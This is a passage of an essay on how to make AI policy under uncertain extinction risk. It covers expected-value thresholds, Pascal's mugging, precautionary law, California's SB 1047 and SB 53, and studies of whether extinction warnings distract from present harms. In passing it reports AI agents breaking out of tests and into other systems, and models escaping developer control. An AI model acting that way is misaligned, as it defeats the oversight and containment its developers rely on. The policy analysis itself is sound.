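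He takes his rough idea of "extremely unlikely" from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that nobody should accept a higher risk than that from a technology that threatens the whole species. But AI has no natural unit like a flight, so it isn't clear whether the limit applies to each year, each new model or the whole century. One in 10 million every year adds up to one in 100,000 over a century, which is still far below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

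Narayanan and Kapoor think whoever wants a restriction should have to justify the risk estimate behind it. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a government that stops a company from releasing an AI model for anyone to download does owe an explanation, especially when most of the harm from the restriction falls on a few people. Narayanan and Kapoor would examine low estimates just as hard if people used those to argue for restrictions.

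One reply is that AI developers also impose something on people who reasonably disagree. If a factory stores explosives next to a school, the parents never agreed to the risk, and even very liberal states restrict what people may do to their neighbours. But the parents can point to other explosions as evidence. With AI, people disagree about whether the neighbours are in danger at all, so the principle of liberty can't settle the matter for either side, though it does require the government to offer reasons that a doubter could check.

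The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Price is mainly discussing how much evidence a risk needs to deserve attention, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing how much is needed to justify restricting someone. A government could fund research into AI takeover and refuse to ban downloadable models on the same weak evidence, and this would be consistent with both positions. They would disagree about measures in between, such as compulsory safety tests. Price mentions that criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a bad mistake, and Narayanan and Kapoor in effect want governments to bear the same burden when they restrict AI.

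### What each mistake costs

Both arguments depend on the consequences of being wrong. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), developed a general account of this from Carl Hempel's idea of *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. Douglas argues that this decision should depend partly on what would happen if it were wrong.

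Her example is laboratory research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Researchers give dioxins to some animals and not others. Some animals in both groups develop cancer, so the researchers must choose how big a difference between the groups counts as an effect of the chemical. If they require a large difference, they will miss some real dangers, but if they accept a small one, they will raise more false alarms. They can reduce both kinds of error only by improving the experiment, for instance by using more animals. Otherwise they have to choose which error they would rather make, and they can't decide that from toxicology alone.

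A simple calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Suppose a false alarm costs A, a missed danger costs B, and the probability of danger is p. Acting is better than waiting if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means that

p > A / (A + B)

If a doctor thinks that sending home a patient with a heart attack is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy one overnight, she should keep anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1%. A juror who would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Price quotes Douglas making the same contrast between emergency rooms and courts.

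Some philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, have argued that scientists should report the evidence and let the people who use it weigh the consequences. Douglas gives two answers. The public treats a scientist's statement as authoritative, so a careless one can do harm before any official has weighed it. Scientists also make many judgments that never reach an official, such as how to classify an ambiguous tumour. Douglas's argument has limits, and *Inductive Risk*, a later paper, mentions critics who say scientists can often withhold or postpone judgment instead. That is harder for a scientist advising a minister on a bill that is about to come to a vote.

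None of this makes a catastrophe more probable. Hempel held that a value judgment can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it, and Douglas agrees. A machine that would kill eight billion people is no more likely to exist than one that would kill eight. The size of the harm can be a good reason to act on weak evidence, but it does not strengthen that evidence.

### When a precaution pays for itself

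The heart attack formula assumes that the doctor's action removes the whole danger. Laws seldom do, so a policymaker needs a slightly different one. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that risk the policy would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the policy. On average, the policy is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

Suppose we value each of eight billion lives at 1 million dollars. L is then 8 quadrillion dollars, excluding people not yet born. A policy that costs 100 billion dollars and halves the risk is worthwhile if p is above 100 billion divided by 4 quadrillion, or 1 in 40,000.

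Nearly everyone who has published an estimate of the risk of extinction by AI puts it above that line. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the policy would be worth about 15 trillion dollars, or 150 times its cost. Even at 0.015%, which Narayanan and Kapoor would accept as an optimist's figure, it would be worth 600 billion dollars, six times its cost. If Hubinger's 10% were too high by a factor of 100, the policy would still be worth far more than its cost.

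The choice of estimate matters more for an expensive policy. If halving the risk meant giving up $10 trillion worth of medicines and other benefits, the threshold would rise to 1 in 400, or 0.25%. The superforecasters' median is just above that, and the optimist's figure is far below it.

The weakest number in the calculation is usually r. People argue endlessly about p, but they often assume that a policy aimed at a risk will reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do the opposite. A pause might hand the lead to a less careful developer, for example, or restrictions on downloadable models might keep outside researchers from finding their faults. If a policy is equally likely to cut the risk by half and to raise it by half, the average value of r is

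0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0

The expected benefit is then zero whatever p and L are, and the policy wastes 100 billion dollars. Enormous stakes are no reason to adopt this policy, because they are equally enormous if it backfires.

This works only if the chances of helping and backfiring are almost equal, though. If the chance that the policy helps is 51% and the chance that it backfires is 49%, r is 0.01 and the threshold for p is 1 in 800, or 0.125%. A person who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should then favour the policy, even though hardly anyone could defend a decision based on so small a difference in public. This result helps Narayanan and Kapoor more than their claim about backfiring does, because the formula turns small differences between poorly supported guesses into confident recommendations worth trillions of dollars. A legislator would do better to ask how a policy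 is supposed to help, and what the strongest reason is to think it would do the opposite.

### Pascal's mugging

The formula can also justify almost anything if L is large enough. Narayanan and Kapoor mention people who count extinction as an unimaginably large loss because it would prevent every life that might have followed. Reducing the risk of extinction would then always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk was. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite.

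Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a version without infinities, under a name that Yudkowsky coined. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with far more, produced by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a trillion. The mugger then promises him two trillion times what is in the wallet. If Pascal cares only about the average result, he has to hand over the wallet. Lowering his estimate doesn't help him much, because the mugger can always promise more.

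Pascal could set a limit on how good or bad he considers any outcome. Once the mugger's promise reaches that limit, a larger promise is no more attractive. But a government that treated every disaster with more than a billion deaths as equally bad would see no point in reducing a guaranteed death toll from eight billion to two billion.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which men of that age do not usually worry about. But if a thousand new technologies each carry an independent 1 in 20,000 risk of extinction, a government that follows Buffon's rule will ignore every one of them and accept a total risk of about 5%.

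Another idea is to be more suspicious of a claim the more lives it says depend on the listener, since very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of billions. This gives a reason to doubt the mugger, but a few people have been in something like that position. In October 1962 Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, reportedly refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. If he had been suspicious enough, he would have concluded that his own situation was practically impossible.

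Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every solution has some drawback of this kind. Suppose you are certain to save a thousand lives, and somebody offers to multiply that number by a thousand if you accept a 99.9% chance of success instead. Most people would accept. He then repeats the offer, each time multiplying the lives by a thousand and your chance of success by 0.999. After 10,000 rounds, your chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid accepting that gamble, you must at some point refuse a thousandfold gain because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements leaves you better off.

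Price replies that this has little to do with AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. He is right if we go by the published estimates. The calculation above gave a large benefit without counting future generations, and it used a probability that Buffon would have taken seriously.

His reply needs two qualifications. First, the mugger could also claim a 10% chance of keeping his word, so a high claimed probability counts as evidence only if the person claiming it has some competence. Price accepts that we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. Second, the probability that matters is how much a single decision changes the risk. If the total risk is 1% and a small grant would remove a ten-thousandth of it, the grant raises the chance of survival by one in a million. If we value each life at a million dollars, the grant is still worth 8 billion dollars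 on average, but people who dislike acting on tiny probabilities may feel much as Pascal did about the mugger's offer.

### Two precautionary principles

Many governments say they follow a precautionary principle when science is uncertain, but the name covers at least two rules.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This only removes one excuse for delay. A government that follows it may still decide that the evidence is too poor or the measure too expensive, and it may leave the burden of proof where it was.

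A group of scientists and campaigners adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They said that when an activity threatens health or the environment, its proponents, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. If this rule were applied to AI, nobody could train a more capable model without first showing that it was safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids the measures it requires. Suppose a health ministry bans a new drug until the manufacturer proves it harmless. People may die for lack of the drug, so the ministry would first have to prove the ban harmless. Similarly, stopping AI might delay a treatment for malaria. Its supporters can avoid this objection by applying the strong version only to extinction, which is irreversible. But if someone argues that stopping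 AI also raises the risk of extinction, for instance by leaving the world without a defence against engineered diseases, the two sides must again estimate which course is riskier.

Price's principle is closer to the weak version. He wants people to adjust the standard of proof to the stakes, but he doesn't say that developers must prove every new model safe before they train it.

### What courts accept

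Judges have had to turn these ideas into workable rules. In 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics from animal feed because bacteria in animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to humans. Farmers used the drugs to make livestock grow faster, and doctors used the same antibiotics, or close relatives, on people. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition said that one of the drugs, virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

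The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002. Segnana (2002) explains the reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle*. The court said that a government may not base a preventive measure on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically, but that it doesn't need conclusive proof. The judges said the precautionary principle would have no purpose if governments had to wait until people were falling ill. Before acting, a government must have experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the available science allows, and it must show that they found real signs of danger. Several studies, including one on live rats, had given the EU such signs, and the court noted that resistance is practically irreversible once it has spread.

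The judges also held that politicians could decide how much risk society should accept and could depart from the committee's advice, because the scientists on the committee had no democratic mandate. Segnana reports that politicians who did so had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion they were rejecting. A minister who simply finds Hubinger more persuasive than Narayanan would find that condition hard to meet.

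European courts still use the test. *Case Law* (2024), from the law firm Cuatrecasas, summarises it and adds that a government may relax a measure without proof that risk is completely absent, because such proof is practically impossible. In 2021 the EU's highest court relied on the precautionary principle when it upheld restrictions on three pesticides that harm bees, according to Agence Europe's *Commission’s decision to restrict use of three bee-killing neonicotinoid pesticides was justified*.

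The World Trade Organization had made a similar distinction in 1998, in a case the Europeans lost. They had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. Trade rules let a country set its own level of food safety, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that a country can't satisfy this rule by pointing to the uncertainty that always remains because science never proves anything perfectly safe. But it also said that the assessment need not show a minimum probability of harm, that it may cover things a laboratory can't measure, and that a responsible government may follow a minority of qualified scientists, especially when lives are at stake.

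The ban failed even under this seemingly generous standard. The European studies showed that hormones can cause cancer in general, but they didn't examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that such meat might cause one cancer in every million women. The WTO judges noted that this could mean up to 371 people in the European Union, but they gave his figure little weight because it didn't come from research on those residues. The Europeans also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones, and the judges replied that nobody had properly assessed that danger. They therefore concluded that no assessment reasonably supported the ban.

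Neither ruling applies to AI, but together they suggest what evidence a court might want. A safety rule for AI agents that break out of tests would be fairly easy to defend, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reported such incidents and outside investigators have studied one. A ban on superintelligence to prevent extinction would be harder to defend. Its defenders could cite many qualified scientists, which the WTO accepts, but their evidence about today's models would be rather like the general studies on hormones. They would need to show how that evidence applies to machines that nobody has built.

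### The worst case in American law

American environmental law used to require federal agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information about a major project's environmental effects. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, introduced this rule in 1978 for the studies that agencies must complete before approving such projects. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied it to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo there.

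The problem with the rule was that someone could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council replaced it. Agencies still had to consider improbable catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it didn't rest on pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989. In 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations, including the 1986 rule. Agencies now have no common rule on improbable catastrophes. They follow their own procedures under a statute that covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and the Supreme Court has told judges to defer to the agencies.

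Even the 1978 rule only required agencies to study the worst case, and they could then go ahead. Such a study is a much smaller demand than a ban, which may be why the government once accepted such weak evidence for requiring it.

In 2008 two opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, used this law to ask a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation until the government had done a proper environmental review. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid only a small part of the cost and didn't control the machine. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, saying the men could not sue because their fear was speculative and an American review could not have protected the Earth from a European collider. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

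Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint the same year. The judges said that however large the supposed damage, even the destruction of the Earth, the person complaining still had to explain how the experiment might cause it. General distrust of physics wasn't enough. This puts a useful limit on Price's slogan, because the size of a possible catastrophe can greatly reduce the evidence required but doesn't remove the need to explain how it could happen.

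The legal scholar Eric Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* that judges could do more than this without learning particle physics. For example, they could ask whether the scientists' earlier assurances had held up, and whether the people who judged the experiment safe worked for the laboratory. A judge assessing an AI company's safety report could ask the same questions.

### California tries twice

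California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to have a way to shut them down completely, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out large models even if people used them for harmless things, ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous, and lacked what he called an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then asked a group of experts to advise him.

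A year later he signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

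Newsom's experts thought the evidence of danger had grown between SB 1047 and SB 53, but nobody had shown in that time that AI could cause a catastrophe. The state's demands changed more than the evidence did. SB 1047 would have allowed a court to stop the release of a model, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to say what they are doing. A legislator can support that requirement while thinking extinction extremely unlikely. SB 53's obvious weakness is that a company can comply by publishing a poor plan.

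### Rules that produce evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts first published in January 2025, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may arrive too late to be useful.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell addressed the second danger in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but distrust people who demand a great deal of it before any regulation. Tobacco companies made that demand in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, and both delayed regulation for years. AI companies also hold much of the information a regulator would need. Casper and his colleagues therefore want the first regulations to make the risks easier to find and study, and they list 15 ways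 to do so.

The comparison with tobacco is a little selective, because people remember the warnings that came true. American shops sold saccharin, an artificial sweetener, with a cancer warning for more than twenty years because it had caused tumours in rats. Researchers found that the mechanism behind the tumours doesn't operate in humans, and the warning came off in 2000. Still, the needless label did much less damage than the delay over cigarettes, which illustrates Douglas's point about unequal errors.

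Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, defended the phrase "evidence-based" in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*. They wrote that governments should base AI policy on evidence but should also use policy to produce it. They proposed that governments protect outside researchers who look for faults in models, track harm after release, and encourage companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. Casper and his colleagues would support nearly all of this. The two groups still disagree mainly about how long a government should tolerate poor evidence before taking stronger action.

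Such policies look good even to someone who has no idea whether a stronger law would help. At the optimist's probability of 0.015%, the policy that was equally likely to halve the risk or raise it by half would be worth 600 billion dollars if it worked and would cost 100 billion, for a net gain of 500 billion. A government that knew the policy would backfire would not adopt it. Learning which is true is therefore worth half of 500 billion dollars, or 250 billion, on average. An inquiry with a 1% chance of finding out would be worth 2.5 billion dollars.

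The trade dispute over hormones is a modest example of this. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the rules let a country take provisional measures when there is too little evidence for a proper assessment, and the Europeans commissioned 17 more studies after they lost.

However, gathering evidence about a risk does not by itself reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay answered that the same policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Publishing safety plans is easily worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, but if the chance of extinction is really 10%, publishing them does little to lower it.

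A trigger is meant to close that gap. The government announces in advance that a stricter rule will follow if it observes a certain thing. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a similar kind of promise, agreeing to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that sets its own threshold can also move it, so a trigger in law would be firmer.

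Such a law might use the number of times AI agents break into other systems per thousand test runs. If the rate doubled after the repairs of 2026, developers would need a licence to connect their most capable agents to the internet. If it stayed low for three years while the agents improved, some of the reporting duties would lapse. The Mechanize founders expect the rate to fall and many of their critics fear it will rise, so each side could accept the law expecting to win, without first agreeing on p(doom). An independent body would have to count the break-ins, because a company could otherwise lower its rate by testing less.

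This would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the first failure that matters may also be the last. If it is, a trigger that waits for failures will go off too late or not at all. They would need a trigger based on what AI systems can do rather than on the harm they have done. For example, the stricter rule might begin when AI does most of the work of designing its own successor. The rule could then take effect before anything has gone wrong, but it could also turn out to be unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a reason to think this ability is dangerous, and legislators would have to agree on which ability to use while there is still time to write it into the law.

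## Deciding whether to respond in public

A scientist who finds a warning of extinction weak may still hesitate to say so on television. Arguing with the warning repeats it, and repeating it may help the people who issued it. That could happen in four ways, and each needs different evidence:

- A reply might keep people thinking about extinction until they care less about present harms. Experimenters can test this by comparing people who have just read about extinction with people who haven't.
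- It might use up newspaper space and legislators' time. To find out, somebody has to count articles, hearings, laws and grants.
- It might make a fringe claim look like one side of a serious scientific dispute. The relevant evidence is what audiences believe about expert opinion after they have heard both sides.
- It might advertise AI, because a machine that could kill everyone sounds like a powerful product. This calls for evidence about why investors, customers and governments spent their money.

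Most researchers have studied the effects of warnings, and few have studied replies to them. The findings on warnings are still useful, because a reply usually repeats the warning. But a reply also gives people reasons to doubt the warning, so its effect may differ.

### What five headlines did

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, *PNAS*, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction hypothesis on individuals. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

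Hoes and Gilardi put each participant in one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, another's as a cause of harm today, and the third's as a benefit. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened. In June, they rated all three.

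The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. Readers rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. (On a ten-point scale in June the rise was 0.31, but that could easily have been chance.) If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The changes, compared with the group that read nothing, were these:

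| Experiment | Rating of present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| June | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
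| May | Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | Impact if they happen | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Anyone who runs dozens of tests will get some low values by luck, and the adjusted figure corrects for this.

Six of the seven changes are rises, though only one of those is statistically convincing. The seventh is a fall, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, with an adjusted P of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not appear in the larger June experiment.

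The June result is still consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points, because its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points either way. If we give the two experiments roughly equal weight, the average is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. The May and June results also differ by more than chance would usually produce. This might be partly because half of the May sample was British, or because each person in May rated one randomly chosen present harm, whereas people in June rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is accurate and more cautious than their title.

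Ratings also don't measure competition for institutional attention, which is part of the distraction hypothesis. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas a legislature's agenda forms over months and depends on lobbyists, party leaders and the experts whom staff know how to contact. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but say the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question. They also cite researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms harder to see.

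Arvind Narayanan made the same distinction when the experiments appeared. He wrote on X that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, although he had changed his mind over a year earlier for other reasons. He had worried about both individual opinion and the coalitions that lobby for laws, and he thought neither fear had come true. He wrote that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work without wanting to cooperate.

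### Newspapers, parliaments and grants

Present harms are easy to find in the press. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model list the negative effects of AI in each article. The model found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. Existential risks made up 6.7% of the North American coverage, while societal risks made up 50.9%. The sample leaves out most paywalled articles, but those would have to be very different to reverse that ratio.

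The ratio might still have been higher without the extinction stories. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, a 2024 study of news language, reports that journalists wrote more about danger after ChatGPT came out, and that they more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which. Nobody can assign those mentions to either side. The same heading can also cover different fears. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) places about a fifth of American articles under failures and safety of AI systems. Right-leaning outlets used such stories to discuss extinction, while left-leaning ones used them to discuss chatbots with weak safeguards.

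A better test is to look at what happens to discussion of present harms when talk of extinction suddenly increases, as it did in Sweden after ChatGPT's release. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers there for opinion articles published from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were mainly about it. Three academics read the 74 and judged that the main argument concerned a short-term risk in 31, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32. Both kinds of warning became more common from January 2023, but short-term warnings increased more.

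Eleven of the 74 articles warned of long-term risks, and these came from a small group, with one mathematician writing four of them. None of the 14 articles by politicians raised a long-term risk, nor did any of the 15 that computer scientists wrote or co-wrote. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another under a headline that means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". (One of the researchers had co-written the second article, so a colleague classified it.) If the first article prompted the second, a warning about extinction led to an article about present harms, contrary to the second article's headline.

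Parliaments show little sign of displacement either. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024. Members talked about AI much more after ChatGPT, mainly because of ethics and regulation. The Americans also emphasised defence, and the Singaporeans emphasised economic innovation and the workforce. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, the period in which it adopted the AI Act. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, reports that the Parliament's narratives hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. Members kept describing AI as something governments could manage through coordinated rules.

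These results count against a takeover of the agenda, but both studies use broad categories. "Ethics and regulation" could include a speech about extinction, and the narrative could stay stable even if a committee changed which witnesses it invited. The US Senate's Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. But at a hearing on principles for regulation in July 2023, the witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom worry about catastrophe. People with other concerns might reasonably have wanted one of those three places.

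The clearest example of an agenda tilted towards extreme risks is that of the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk concerned dangerous misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth covered all other risks, including those to democracy and human rights. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but we can't tell from the agenda whether they did.

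Public concern doesn't lead directly to legislation. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared almost five million tweets about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Increases in public attention tended to come before increases in congressional attention, but only when people discussed AI in general or its economic effects. Ethics came up in 5% of the public's tweets and 28% of Congress's, so the politicians' interest in it evidently came from elsewhere. A headline that changes what voters worry about may therefore have little effect on a committee. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning organisations, doubt that extinction headlines move voters for long. They concluded, a year before Coxon's resignation, that such messages had produced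 no sustained mobilisation.

The few figures on grants also support this. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about extinction, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Nobody knows what they would have given otherwise, so the grants rule out a collapse in funding but not a smaller loss.

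All of this predates the dispute of autumn 2026, which was much louder. Anyone who believes that dispute distracted legislators from present harms can now check by comparing the number of hearings and bills about those harms in the year before Coxon's post with the number in the year after it.

### The distraction argument, step by step

Critics usually assert that talk of extinction distracts people, but they don't say how. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to work out the missing steps from editorials, interviews and blog posts. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate their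 bills on future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from real harms today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed both investors and the people who worry about AI. Executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but tobacco and energy executives had it too while playing down the dangers of their products, so the influence more likely comes from money than from extinction talk.

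They find less evidence that companies steer discussion towards the distant future. When Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained that the company had used restrictive contracts to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would suggest that it did not want to publicise those risks. As for politicians, Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047.

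The second premise depends on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a law about present harms may also reduce future ones, and that existential risk can draw attention to AI's other problems. They concede that some measures compete. A developer who spends money on removing biased text from training data may be doing nothing about loss of control.

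These objections are good, but they mostly show that critics haven't proved their case. ChatGPT explains a boom in investment, but warnings may still have added to it. One of the six institutions behind the paper, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned about extinction risk for years, so the paper's choice of examples deserves a close look. The example of Newsom's veto is also out of date. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk, and two weeks later he signed a law on companion chatbots, prompted largely by harm to teenagers. These laws are better evidence than the veto because they show a state legislating on both subjects within a month.

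### Free publicity

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, believes that the warnings did increase investment. In March 2026 he argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said human-level AI was close had wanted to slow it down but had sped it up instead. He wrote that they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to national survival. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dealt so aggressively with Anthropic when it resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. Marcus also says that melodrama drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. He still wants much more work on AI safety, and fears that nobody will listen when the threat is real.

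His essay offers a plausible story but very little evidence about what investors or officials were thinking. Better evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in advanced AI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had some reason to enjoy saying this, since Yudkowsky wants OpenAI closed, but it fits what other founders have said, and warnings about AI do seem to have helped create the leading companies.

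It doesn't follow that they explain the hundreds of billions of dollars that came later. By then the companies had products and customers, and investors could judge them by their revenue without having read Yudkowsky. Anthropic's valuation when its shares began trading shows that two months of warnings from its own staff didn't scare investors off, but not whether the warnings attracted any.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists further ways companies might gain from talk of extinction. It makes their technology sound sophisticated, gives executives a place in discussions of regulation, and lets them call for rules on future superintelligence while avoiding rules on ordinary products. Media companies profit from it too. The paper adds that well-meaning academics may promote corporate interests by joining in.

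Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that largely took for granted social media companies' power to control behaviour and presented it as terrifying. Belief in that power could well lead advertisers to spend more on Facebook.

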